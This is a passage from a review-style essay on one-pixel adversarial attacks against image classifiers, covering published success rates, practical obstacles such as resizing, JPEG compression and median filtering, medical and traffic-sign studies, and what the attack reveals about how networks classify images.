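| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 5,100 |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 21.0% | 5,100 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 47.7% | 5,100 |

The success rate for ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet is less than half the rate on ImageNet, even though TinyImageNet pictures are only 64 by 64 pixels, so five pixels cover about twelve times as large a share of them as of a standard ImageNet picture. The two networks share a design but learned from different pictures and classes, and those differences evidently can outweigh the effect of picture size.

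If an iteration is one query, these searches were also about an eighth as long as the original. In one setting, the rearranging attack fooled ResNet-50 on 94.5% of ImageNet images, changing about 29 pixels on average.

Morshed and colleagues also list OPA4HR, an attack on networks of this generation that estimates gradients from small differences between queries. They report that it cut the number of queries by about half on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, but they don't give its success rate.

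### Vision transformers and multimodal models

All the ImageNet rates above are for convolutional networks designed in 2015 or earlier. Many later systems instead use a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches, often of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and lets every patch influence every other from the first layer on. Multimodal models, which take both pictures and text, usually have a vision transformer as their image encoder. CLIP, a well-known encoder, learned to match pictures with their captions and can classify a picture by comparing it with a list of written labels.

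Nobody seems to have published a success rate for the one-pixel attack on a current vision transformer or multimodal model. Morshed and colleagues searched studies published up to February 2026 and found virtually no such tests with standardised figures for vision transformers, their Swin and masked-autoencoder variants, or the encoders of models like CLIP. Their diagram of the field lists vision transformers among the target models, but their table of the networks the studies attacked contains none.

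Their review could have missed relevant studies because it included only English-language journal and conference papers, and they couldn't obtain 25 of the 73 papers they wanted to read in full. They also warn that the gap is not evidence that newer designs are more robust or more vulnerable.

The closest test to a one-pixel attack on multimodal models is *XSPA* (2026), which presents an attack that changes only pixels lying on an X. The attack disrupted four CLIP-style encoders and six models built on such encoders, in classification, captioning and answering questions about pictures. Because the shape is fixed, the attack doesn't have to search for positions, but it alters far more than one pixel. An X with one-pixel-wide lines running from corner to corner of a 224 by 224 picture would contain 448 pixels. The results therefore don't indicate how often changing a single pixel would mislead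 these models.

A vision transformer's design could make it more or less vulnerable to a one-pixel change than a convolutional network, and only testing would show which. An altered pixel is one of 256 in its patch, so it may have little effect on the patch's embedding. But that embedding can affect those of all the other patches from the first layer, whereas in a convolutional network a change spreads gradually from layer to layer.

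Such a test would not take much compute. A CLIP-style encoder returns a score for each label on its list, and differential evolution needs only these scores. Roith and colleagues used about 9.4 million queries to attack 1,000 pictures on Inception-v3 with differential evolution, and the same test on a vision transformer would take at most ten million.

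## Whether the attack works outside benchmarks: access, image processing and medical images

Nearly all the success rates so far come from researchers who ran the network on their own computers and gave it the altered pixel values directly. To attack a system in use, someone has to make a change that survives whatever processing the picture goes through before it reaches the network. In their follow-up, *Attacking convolutional neural network using differential evolution*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai conceded that the one-pixel attack "does not fully consider the constraints in practice".

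### Access to the network and the picture

Differential evolution compares candidates by their class probabilities, so a service that returns only a label blocks this search. An attacker can still try the eight extreme colours at every pixel and check whether the label changes. This takes at most 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 picture but up to about 400,000 for a photograph of ImageNet size, so hiding the probabilities helps much more for larger images.

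An online service can also limit queries, charge for them, or detect thousands of nearly identical pictures from one customer. An attacker with a copy of the network can avoid these obstacles by running the whole search on the copy and sending the target only the finished picture.

Su and colleagues also argued in the follow-up that an attacker needs no more access to change five pixels than to change one, because finding the best pixel already requires being able to alter any pixel in the picture. This weakens the case for stopping at one pixel. It is hard to think of a system that would let an intruder change one pixel and no others.

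Cameras are a much harder target. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) points out that a traffic sign's position in the video and the quality of the video change continuously as a car moves. At 30 frames per second and one query per frame, 12,400 queries would take almost seven minutes, and by then the car would have passed the sign. *Targeted Attention Attack on Deep Learning Models in Road Sign Recognition* (2020) similarly calls it potentially infeasible to compute a new minimal change for each frame.

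### Resizing

A network accepts pictures of one size, so most systems shrink a photograph first. The resizing method determines whether a changed pixel survives. Nearest-neighbour resizing, which Su and colleagues used for ImageNet, copies only some of the pixels. Shrinking a photograph from 500 by 375 pixels to 227 by 227 this way keeps about 27% of its pixels. An attacker who knows which pixels are kept can alter one of them in the original file, and the change will reach the network intact.

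If the resizing method averages pixels, each new pixel in this example combines about 3.6 old ones, so the average change of 158 levels per channel that Su and colleagues needed on AlexNet would shrink to about 43. When a 12-megapixel photograph is reduced to 224 by 224, each new pixel combines about 240 old ones, and turning one of them from black to white changes the new pixel by about one level out of 255. The attacker could alter all 240 instead, but that would be a small patch, not one pixel.

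### JPEG compression

JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. A single altered pixel adds a little to nearly all 64. If its brightness changes by 150 levels, the typical contribution to a pattern is 150/8, or about 19. At a quality setting of 50, the standard rounding step for roughly two thirds of the patterns is more than twice that, so in a smooth part of the picture most of those contributions round to zero. What remains of the change is a faint smudge across the block. At a quality of 95, the steps are about a tenth as large, and most of the change survives.

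Few measurements exist of how image processing affects one-pixel attacks. Morshed and colleagues write that compression, resizing or denoising can weaken or completely neutralise a one-pixel change, but they give no success rate for one-pixel attacks after JPEG compression. The JPEG figure in their review, a 12.5% attack success rate at quality 20, is for the fast gradient sign method, which alters every pixel. Compression at quality 20 also visibly damages the picture.

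An attack that barely succeeds can also be fragile. Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues (2023), in *SeVuc*, call an adversarial example robust if the wrong class leads the others by a wide margin, since compression or resizing is then less likely to reverse the label. Su and colleagues' successful attacks on the original CIFAR-10 test set had an average confidence of at most about 60%, so in many pictures the wrong class probably led so narrowly that processing could undo the attack.

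### Median filtering

A median filter replaces each value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, usually 3 by 3 pixels. If a pixel has a red value of 106 and its eight neighbours have 100, 102, 104, 105, 107, 108, 110 and 111, the median of the nine is 106. If an attacker raises the pixel's red value to 255, the median becomes 107.

However extreme its value, one altered pixel can move the median of a nine-pixel window only as far as the next value in the sorted list. This limit holds even if the attacker knows about the median filter and searches with it in place. Five altered pixels in the same window can set the median to any value, because they are a majority of the nine. The filter is therefore a strong defence against one altered pixel but a much weaker one against five.

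Morshed and colleagues report several tests of smoothing and repair on CIFAR-10. A denoising network that cleans selected patches had a 98.6% success rate against one-pixel attacks on a ResNet, but it risks altering legitimate detail. In a 2023 evaluation by Arvidsson, Al-Mashahedi and Boldt, spatial smoothing reached an AUC of 0.982. This probably measures detection, in which case the method rated a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 98.2% of the time. Adding random noise did much worse, with 49% accuracy.

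### The authors' concession and their reply

Su and colleagues discuss two detectors of this kind. One reduces noise in the picture and checks whether the label changes. The other, feature squeezing, by Xu, Evans and Qi, reduces the number of colour levels or smooths the picture, then compares the network's outputs before and after. Su and colleagues do not expect their attack to resist such detectors significantly better than other attacks that change few pixels. They describe this as a trade-off for a method that is simple and takes little computation.

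They reply that the checks take time, because the system must process each picture and classify it again. They think this could be too slow for security cameras and self-driving cars, which handle many frames per second. They add that nobody fully understands how the processing affects accuracy on ordinary pictures.

The argument about time is not very strong, since a detector adds only one or a few classifications per picture, while the attacker needs thousands. A system that always filters its pictures and classifies them once adds none. Security cameras and self-driving cars are also where an attacker has the least control over a single pixel. The worry about accuracy is more serious, since a 3 by 3 filter removes a lot of detail from a picture only 32 pixels wide.

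Su and colleagues also argue that a detector leaves the underlying problem unsolved, because the network still treats two nearly identical pictures differently. That is true, but it concerns what networks have learned and doesn't make the attack more practical.

### Whether people notice the pixel

The attack doesn't limit how much a pixel's colour can change, and successful attacks moved each colour channel by about half its range or more, though Morshed and colleagues describe the change as imperceptible. Marchisio and colleagues estimate visibility by dividing the change at each pixel by the standard deviation of the values around it, because people notice a change less in a busy area than in a smooth one. By this measure, a bright dot on a plain background is about as visible as a one-pixel change can be.

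Viewing size also affects whether people notice the changed pixel. On an ordinary desktop monitor, a CIFAR-10 picture at its natural size is less than a centimetre wide, and few people would notice one odd pixel in it. If the picture is enlarged to eight centimetres so that a viewer can see what it shows, each pixel becomes a 2.5-millimetre square. An ImageNet picture is already about six centimetres wide at its natural size, with pixels a quarter of a millimetre across. The changed pixel is therefore easiest to hide in large photographs, but the attack usually fails on them.

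Tests with human viewers are rare. The review by Morshed and colleagues lists an "81% human detection rate" for OPA2D, the 2021 hybrid attack, but elsewhere describes the 81% as "recognition" of its results, so its meaning is unclear. If it means that people found the altered pixel four times in five, it contradicts the claim of invisibility, particularly as the review also credits OPA2D with making the colour change 20% smaller. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), which studied attacks on many pixels of traffic-sign pictures, reports that some changes that were small when summed over the pixels did not look small to people.

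### A breast cancer detector

Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues ran the most detailed applied test in *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (2020). They attacked IBM's open-source mitosis detector, which Alatalo and colleagues later mapped in detail. The detector scores small patches of a microscope slide between 0 and 1. Pathologists count dividing cells to judge how fast a tumour is growing.

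Korpihalkola and colleagues treated the detector as a black box, sending images to a copy of it through a web interface and using only the score it returned. They attacked only patches that the detector classified correctly and confidently, with a score of at least 0.9 for mitosis or at most 0.1 for normal tissue.

They used a population of 200 and up to 100 generations. Unlike Su and colleagues, they kept the crossover step and built new candidates around the best one found so far. Searches for a pixel that would hide mitosis took 44 generations on average, or about 9,000 queries. The whole experiment must have used around 50 million queries. That is easy with a private copy of the model but implausible against a hospital's own system.

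| | Hiding mitosis | Inventing mitosis |
|---|---|---|
| Patches attacked | 5,343 | 80,725 |
| Searches that stopped after the first 200 candidates | 1,594 (30%) | 80,520 (99.7%) |
| Searches that continued | 3,749 | 205 |
| Reported to cross a score of 0.5 | 3,407 | 173 |
| Share of the searches that continued | 91% | 84% |
| Share of all patches attacked | 64% | 0.2% |
| Median score before and after, searches that continued | 0.96 to 0.14 | 0.048 to 0.31 |

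The headline rates of 91% and 84% leave out all searches that stopped at the start, which Korpihalkola and colleagues count as failures. Over all patches, changing one pixel hid mitosis in 64% of cases and almost never made it appear in normal patches. The software ended a search when the candidates' scores were too similar. This happened in nearly all the normal patches, because 200 different one-pixel changes had practically no effect. A longer search might have found more, but Korpihalkola and colleagues report that a stricter stopping tolerance did not help.

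The 84% success rate is probably wrong too. If 173 of 205 scores had ended above 0.5, the median could not be 0.31, and the average would be at least 0.44 instead of the reported 0.36. The 173 may be the number of attacks that stayed below 0.5, which would leave 32 successes, or 16%. That fits the reported average and spread well.

Korpihalkola and colleagues suspect that the detector had learned to look for large dark blobs. A bright pixel inside a blob can disturb it, but one pixel can't create a blob. Hiding dividing cells from the detector is therefore easier than making it report false ones. It is probably also more dangerous for a patient, because overlooking dividing cells makes a tumour seem less aggressive.

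They also write that changing one pixel of a whole slide can reverse the automatic diagnosis, but their experiment did not test this. They altered separate patches. A tumour's growth score depends on dividing cells in many places, so an attacker would probably have to alter many patches to change it. Slide scanners also commonly store images with JPEG compression, while the experiment used lossless PNG patches.

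The altered pixels were conspicuous. Attacks that hid mitosis most often used pure yellow (2,214 attacks), and another 122 used pure white. Korpihalkola and colleagues admit that the pixel "may be somewhat prominent" and that defending against it should be easy, but argue that an intruder could insert it just before the analysis, when nobody is looking. However, an intruder with that much control over a hospital's files could replace the whole picture or edit the report.

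Korpihalkola and colleagues mention that transmission errors could also corrupt one pixel by accident. Their results give little reason to expect harm from a single error. In their example of hidden mitosis, even the best of the first 200 candidates lowered the score only to about 0.5.

### Other medical images

More recently, Huang, Sahel and colleagues (2025) studied a classifier for breast ultrasound images in *One Pixel Can Change the Diagnosis*. They combined one-pixel changes with estimates of the network's uncertainty to find regions that an attacker could exploit, and proposed extra training and safeguards for those regions. According to Morshed and colleagues, the accuracy of the classifier, a ResNet-50, fell from 88% to 69%. If the changes only turned right answers into wrong ones, they worked on about 22% of the images it had classified correctly, which is in the same range as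 the rates for ordinary photographs of similar size.

Morshed and colleagues list the result under both "One-Pixel Blackout" and the Torchattacks library, so it is unclear whether the drop came from a search or from simply turning pixels black. The ultrasound collection they list has only 780 images in three classes.

According to the review, a 2024 study by Tsai and Lin on skin and tissue pictures found a much higher rate, around 90%. The pictures come from MedMNIST, which includes versions as small as 28 by 28 pixels, and clinics are unlikely to diagnose from pictures that small. Tsai and Lin also found colour pictures easier to attack than greyscale ones, which makes sense because the search can vary three numbers in a colour pixel but only one in a greyscale pixel.

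### Traffic signs

Huang, Jiang and Xia tested the attack on physical traffic signs in a study published in 2023. Morshed and colleagues give the success rate as 25% at viewing angles up to 45 degrees, but credit it to "Liu et al." and to a reference about depth maps. They also say that lighting and other conditions lowered the classifier's confidence by 9.2% to 10.9%, but don't specify whether this was confidence in the right label or the wrong one. They don't give the number of signs or photographs, so the 25% could be based on very few.

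To change a pixel on a real sign, an attacker has to use a sticker or a spot of paint. If a sign 60 centimetres wide fills a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, one pixel covers a square of about 2 centimetres. The spot will rarely line up with the camera's grid, so its colour usually spreads over two or four pixels and mixes with the sign's own. The attacker also can't run the search on the moving car's system and must choose the spot beforehand, using photographs and another network.

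Attacks that alter more of the picture are far more effective, at least on stored images. In the 2019 study of traffic-sign pictures, such an attack succeeded 97.3% of the time against a network that labelled 96.53% of unaltered pictures correctly. It used 720 queries per picture (four candidates in each of 180 rounds), less than a tenth of the number a successful one-pixel search usually takes.

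Even strong attacks on traffic signs may not work on real cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, note that earlier researchers had generally tested only academic models. Their tests on commercial systems showed that success against one system did not generalise to others. One likely reason is that some commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, so an attack that works for only a few frames has no effect.

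### Real incidents

Nobody appears to have documented a one-pixel attack on a system in use. Morshed and colleagues describe none among the 32 studies they kept, even though these cover facial-expression software and networks that detect eavesdropping on quantum communication links. Korpihalkola and colleagues cite a steady rise in attacks on medical networks and suggest that attackers might alter images to demand a ransom or harm a particular patient, but they report no case of this. Such attacks could still have happened, since a hospital might never notice one altered patch among thousands.

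## What single-pixel vulnerability does and does not show about classifiers

Su and colleagues presented the one-pixel attack partly as a way to learn how networks divide up the space of possible images, a purpose that doesn't depend on whether anyone could use it against a real system. They and later researchers drew several conclusions about classifiers from the attack, some much better supported by the evidence than others.

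### Whether a network's output is continuous

Su and colleagues claimed that a deep network's output "is not continuous". Szegedy and colleagues had made a similar claim in 2013, describing networks as "fairly discontinuous to a significant extent". A function is continuous if the change in its output can be made as small as one likes by making the change in its input small enough. Both groups had seen a small change in a picture produce a very different answer, and they took this to mean that the output jumps.

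In a standard network, the probabilities change continuously with the input, though the label can jump. The weighted sums are continuous. So is ReLU, the usual non-linear function, which replaces negative numbers with zero; its graph has a corner at zero but no gap. Pooling, softmax and batch normalisation (which uses fixed averages after training) are also continuous, and a chain of continuous functions is continuous. A network built from step functions that switch from 0 to 1 could have jumps in its probabilities, but the one-pixel experiments did not use such networks.

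Szegedy and colleagues' own analysis implies that AlexNet's output varies continuously with its input. For each layer, they calculated the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen a change, measured in the L2 norm. The factors were 2.75 for the first layer, then 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product, leaving out the normalisation layers, is about 793,000. This limit is finite, which is enough for continuity, but it is too loose to protect any picture in practice. They stressed that small factors would rule out adversarial examples, but large ones don't prove that they exist.

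A finite limit also conflicts with a suggestion they made at the end of the same paper. They wondered whether adversarial examples might be extremely rare and yet dense, like the rational numbers, so that some lie next to virtually every test picture. If the right class leads every other class by a score of Δ, and the whole network can lengthen a change by a factor of at most L, then no change shorter than

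Δ / (√2 · L)

can alter the label. Every picture with any lead at all therefore has a safe zone around it, though the zone may be tiny.

The attack does show that a classifier's output can be steep in some directions. Kotyan and Vargas (2022), in *Adversarial robustness assessment*, measured the L2 length of successful one-pixel changes on seven CIFAR-10 networks. The averages were between 172 and 192 colour levels, or about 0.7 if each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Szegedy and colleagues had added random noise about four times as long (about 2.8) to MNIST pictures, and it caused errors on at most 0.8% of them for the three networks with hidden layers. The data sets differ, but changing the right pixel clearly has far more effect than a random change of the same length.

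A classifier's steepest directions spread over many pixels, however, so one-pixel changes are not the most efficient ones. When Kotyan and Vargas let every colour value move by at most one level, the successful changes had an average length of 39 levels. These changes succeeded on between 13% and 47% of the pictures, depending on the network, compared with between 20% and 61% for one-pixel changes. Kotyan and Vargas say that the faint changes needed only about 12% as much perturbation as the one-pixel attack, but the lengths in their results give about 21%.

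### How close a vulnerable picture is to a boundary

Su and colleagues suggested that a vulnerable picture might lie near the boundaries to several classes at once. When the attack succeeds, the picture must lie near at least one boundary, because the line from the original to the altered picture crosses one. The distance to that boundary is at most the length of the change, which is about 0.7 on average. This is short compared with the distance between two pictures made of random colours, which would be about 23 on the same scale.

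The claim that an image is "one pixel away" from another class is much weaker if distance counts only how many pixels change and ignores how much they change. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) show why with a simple model in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*. They divide the input space into cells using m flat boundaries whose weights have random signs. If one input is raised far enough, the sign of its weight for each boundary determines which side of that boundary the picture ends up on. To reach a chosen cell this way, an attacker needs an input whose m signs match that cell. There are 2^m possible sign patterns, so a match is likely once there are more than about 2^m inputs.

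With 20 boundaries, that takes about a million inputs. If the attacker may change two inputs, about 250 are enough, because the two can be combined in different proportions and each pair covers 40 patterns. A colour pixel holds three numbers. By the formula that Shamir and colleagues use, three inputs together cover

2 × (1 + 19 + 171) = 382

of the 1,048,576 patterns. The 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture would then cover roughly 31% of them. In this model, an attacker with free choice of one pixel could move any picture to almost a third of a million cells.

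But the model lets the inputs take any value, and Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't be applied directly to images, where colour levels stop at 0 and 255. The one-pixel result is therefore important because it respects that limit. If a pixel could take any value, we would expect changing one to move a picture across a boundary in almost any classifier, as the out-of-range experiment of 2016 already suggested. Su and colleagues kept colours within the limit and still changed the labels of roughly a quarter to a third of the correctly classified pictures from the original test set.

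Those rates bear on a dispute among theorists. Some explain adversarial examples by the fact that most of the volume of a large region in high dimensions lies close to its edge. Shamir and colleagues object that real pictures of a class may be a tiny fraction of the inputs that get its label. If they all sat in the middle of the region, far from any edge, the argument about volume would not apply to them. The one-pixel rates come from real pictures, and at least a quarter or so of these are not far from an edge.

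The one-pixel success rates don't measure how many pictures lie near a decision boundary, though. In one of Kotyan and Vargas's tests, changing one pixel fooled a ResNet on 29% of the pictures, while changing every colour value by at most three levels fooled it on 74%. If both attacks used the same pictures, the fainter change fooled the network on at least 45% of them where the one-pixel search failed. The faint changes had an average length of 53 levels, less than a third of the usual length of a successful one-pixel change. These pictures were also close to a boundary, but not in a direction that a one-pixel change can take.

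Pictures that the classifier got wrong before the attack should count towards the share of pictures that lie near a boundary, but not towards the share of correct answers that an attacker could turn into errors.

The one-pixel attack's success rates on the original CIFAR-10 test set are all well below half, but other researchers can easily miss this when they cite the result. Shamir and colleagues, for example, wrote that changing one pixel is enough to change the prediction for most of the CIFAR-10 test set.

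### Whether small changes have to add up

Goodfellow and colleagues had explained adversarial examples as the result of many tiny changes adding up in a weighted sum. Su and colleagues replied that this accumulation "might not be necessary" to explain why images are sensitive to small changes, since they had altered only one pixel.

A linear classifier with made-up weights shows what follows from their result. Let it have 3,072 inputs, as for a CIFAR-10 picture, each between 0 and 1, and let every weight have size 0.02. If every input moves by 8/255 in the most damaging direction, the score shifts by

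0.02 × 3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.9

An attacker who may change one pixel controls only three inputs, each of which can move by at most 1, so the largest possible shift is 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. Matching the faint change would take about 32 pixels, all moving across their whole range.

If one pixel instead has three weights of size 0.7 and the rest stay at 0.02, that pixel alone can shift the score by up to 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 when each of its colour channels moves across the full range. Starting from middle grey, the limit is 1.05. The new weights barely increase the effect of the faint change. A third classifier could give zero weight to every pixel except that one.

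| Weights | Largest shift from 8/255 on every input | Largest shift from one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 everywhere | 1.93 | 0.06 |
| 0.02, but 0.7 at one pixel | 1.99 | 2.1 |
| 0.7 at one pixel, zero elsewhere | 0.07 | 2.1 |

Suppose a picture's label changes once the score shifts by 1.5. The faint change then alters the label for the first classifier, the one-pixel change alters it for the third, and either change alters it for the second. The shift from the faint change depends on the sum of all the weights' sizes, while the shift from the one-pixel change depends on the three largest weights that belong to one pixel.

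A successful one-pixel attack suggests that a classifier's sensitivity is concentrated in a few places in the image. The locality test by Vargas and Su supports this for real networks, since a colour change that fooled the network at one pixel rarely worked at a random one. If sensitivity were spread evenly, it would have worked there far more often. The test somewhat exaggerates the concentration, because the search had chosen the colour to suit the original pixel.

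None of this contradicts Goodfellow and colleagues. They argued that linear behaviour in high dimensions is "sufficient" to cause adversarial examples and called it the primary cause, but they did not say it was the only one. Their argument also starts from a different kind of small change, one too small for a sensor or an image file to record, which a sensible classifier should ignore. The successful one-pixel changes moved each colour channel by about half its range, which any image file records. Changing one pixel is therefore small by the L0 count but not in the sense the linear explanation uses. The second classifier in the table shows that both explanations can hold for the same network.

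Accumulation may also play a part in the one-pixel attack, but inside the network. The first layer of AllConv has 96 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, so a pixel away from the edge affects 864 of the layer's outputs. In Network-in-Network, which has 192 filters of 5 by 5, the number is 4,800. The next layer adds up many of these altered values, and a large number of modest changes could shift one of its sums a long way. The attack shows that changes don't have to accumulate across the picture's pixels, but nobody has shown that accumulation plays no part in later layers.

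In Shamir and colleagues' explanation of few-pixel attacks, the number of classes matters more than the number of pixels. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of the input space. Inside one region, a network with m classes has m linear outputs, so an attacker who can adjust about m inputs has as many unknowns as equations and can usually steer all the outputs at once. Each time the picture crosses into a new region, the attacker goes on adjusting the same inputs, so the number of changed inputs stays at about m.

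"A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance" (Shamir et al., 2019) predicts that changing about ten inputs is enough to make a network with ten classes output any chosen class. In a test on an MNIST network, different changes to the same 11 pixels turned a digit that the network recognised with high confidence into any other digit, also with high confidence. The method requires the network's weights and numbers of unlimited precision, and it may take pixels outside the valid range. The prediction doesn't explain why a single pixel can be enough, since a colour pixel has only three inputs. Some of the difference is probably because the paper describes a targeted attack, which is harder than producing just any wrong label.

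### Whether resisting one kind of change means resisting the other

The three linear classifiers suggest that resistance to a one-pixel attack and resistance to a faint change over the whole picture are separate properties. Vargas and Su expected the same of real networks, writing that a network vulnerable to the usual attacks may withstand a one-pixel attack, and vice versa. Yet researchers often test a defence against only one kind of change. Kotyan and Vargas listed 33 earlier papers, hardly any of which had tested both the L0 and the L-infinity limit.

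They preferred these two limits to the L2 norm because a limit on L2 alone doesn't control where the change goes. As an example, they made a picture unrecognisable with a change whose L2 length was only 356, and compared this with a maximum of 765 for one pixel. The correct maximum is about 442, because 765 is the sum of three changes of 255, not their L2 length. The example still holds, since 356 is less than 442.

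For their paired test, Kotyan and Vargas attacked each network twice on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. One attack could change 1, 3, 5 or 10 pixels by any amount. The other could change every colour value by at most 1, 3, 5 or 10 levels out of 255. For both they used CMA-ES, one of the optimisers that Su and colleagues had hoped would improve on differential evolution, with about 40,000 queries per picture. They tested seven networks and then a ResNet with each of three defences:

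- Adversarial training, which adds adversarial pictures to the training set. These came from an attack that changes every value slightly.
- Total variance minimisation, which rebuilds each picture in a smoother form.
- Feature squeezing, which reduces the detail in the picture.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | One pixel | One level everywhere | Ten pixels | Ten levels everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
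| Wide ResNet | 95.12% | 11% | 15% | 94% | 100% |
| DenseNet | 94.54% | 9% | 23% | 78% | 74% |
| ResNet | 92.67% | 12% | 33% | 85% | 83% |
| Network-in-Network | 90.87% | 18% | 11% | 90% | 92% |
| AllConv | 88.46% | 11% | 9% | 77% | 75% |
| CapsNet | 79.03% | 21% | 13% | 57% | 97% |
| LeNet | 73.57% | 58% | 44% | 99% | 100% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 87.11% | 22% | 3% | 86% | 57% |
| ResNet, total variance minimisation | 47.55% | 16% | 4% | 24% | 14% |
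| ResNet, feature squeezing | 92.37% | 17% | 26% | 78% | 74% |

Ten pixels and ten levels can't be treated as equally strong attacks, so the useful comparison is between networks within a column, where the attack is the same.

The clearest result comes from adversarial training, which cut the success rate of the one-level attack on ResNet from 33% to 3% and that of the ten-level attack from 83% to 57%. The success rate of the ten-pixel attack barely changed, from 85% to 86%, and that of the one-pixel attack rose from 12% to 22%. With 100 pictures, chance would produce a rise as large as the one-pixel result about one time in 17, so adversarial training may not have made the network weaker against one pixel, but there is no sign that it helped. Kotyan and Vargas attribute the pattern to the training pictures, which contained only faint changes.

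CapsNet shows the opposite pattern. Changing ten pixels fooled it on 57% of the pictures, the lowest rate among the seven networks, but changing every pixel by up to ten levels fooled it on 97%. Twelve pictures withstood even changes to 127 pixels. The CapsNet row has a flaw, because its pixel figures are identical to those that Kotyan and Vargas had earlier reported for differential evolution, not CMA-ES. The CMA-ES figure for ten pixels was 41%, which would make the contrast larger.

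LeNet did badly on every measure, so the two kinds of weakness sometimes go together. Even when the attacks have similar overall success rates, they don't succeed on exactly the same pictures. On ResNet the ten-pixel and ten-level rates differ by only two points, but only one of the two attacks worked on about 17% of the pictures. That implies both worked on about three quarters of them and neither worked on 7 or 8%.

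The one-pixel column is the least reliable. In a preliminary test on ResNet, differential evolution fooled the network on 24% of the pictures by changing one pixel, while CMA-ES managed only 12%. With three pixels the rates were 70% and 52%, and CMA-ES did better only when it could change ten. So CMA-ES, which Su and colleagues had proposed as an improvement, did worse on the one-pixel attack, at least on this network. In a later run on different pictures, the one-pixel rate for ResNet rose from 12% to 29%, and the rates for Wide ResNet, DenseNet and AllConv also roughly doubled. Kotyan and Vargas attribute the differences between the runs to the choice of pictures, but the increase for ResNet is larger than chance would normally produce with 100 pictures.

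If the plain ResNet's true one-pixel rate is 24% or 29%, it would look no stronger than the adversarially trained one, at 22%. Adversarial training still gave little or no protection against one pixel, but it would no longer appear to have done harm. The large drop against faint changes doesn't depend on the plain ResNet's one-pixel rate.

Resistance to one-pixel changes doesn't bring resistance to faint changes. In recent ImageNet tests by Roith, Bungert and Wacker, Inception-v3 withstood a one-pixel change on most pictures but hardly ever withstood a faint pattern. The evidence that a network trained against faint changes remains vulnerable to one-pixel changes is much thinner. It rests mainly on Kotyan and Vargas's tests of a single defended network on 100 pictures, far fewer than in the ImageNet tests.

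### Whether networks see as people do

Vargas and Su concluded from one-pixel attacks that a network's "understanding" of a dog or a cat is "still very different from human beings". Su and colleagues drew a similar lesson from a picture of a dog that could be misclassified as any of the nine other classes by changing one pixel. Writing about adversarial examples in general, Kotyan and Vargas said that ordinary networks seem unable to grasp concepts or high-level abstractions.

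The argument assumes that a person would give the same answer before and after the change. None of these researchers tested people, but the assumption is safe for clear pictures, since changing one pixel would not make a person mistake a dog for a ship. It is less safe for the blurred and clipped pictures in the Kaggle set. If a person already hesitates between "cat" and "dog", a single pixel might change their answer, so the same behaviour in a network is not evidence that it recognises images differently from people.

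Granting the assumption, the attack proves that a detail people would disregard sometimes determines a network's label. One pixel in 1,024 carries almost no information about what the picture shows. On the original test set, however, most correctly classified pictures kept their label through the whole search, and Su and colleagues call pictures like the dog rare.

The wrong answers are also less strange than the size of the change suggests. Some of the pairs of classes between which the attack worked best, such as cat and dog, are pairs that people would probably call the most alike. A network that had learned nothing useful about what cats look like would not make such selective mistakes. The pattern is more consistent with a network that groups objects roughly as people do but has boundaries between the groups that changing one pixel can cross.

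Removing a network's vulnerability to one-pixel attacks would not make it see as people do, either. A median filter in front of the network removes most isolated dots, so it could stop many of these attacks without changing anything the network has learned. CapsNet resisted ten-pixel attacks better than any of the other six networks, but it mislabelled a fifth of the unaltered pictures, and faint changes fooled it almost every time.

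Changes too faint to see are better evidence than one-pixel changes that classifiers differ from human vision. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a classifier has no good reason to react to changes smaller than the precision of its input, and they compared networks to "a Potemkin village" that works on natural data and fails elsewhere. A person can't see such changes. A one-pixel change is usually visible, so the person and the classifier disagree about how much weight to give it.

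It is also uncertain how widely networks share one-pixel weaknesses. The faint changes that Szegedy and colleagues made to fool one network often fooled others too. When Kotyan and Vargas tried their altered pictures on other networks, the ones with a few changed pixels fooled them less often than most of the ones with faint changes. They suggest that the positions of vulnerable pixels depend more on the particular network. If so, a successful one-pixel attack reveals more about one trained network than about how such networks classify images in general.
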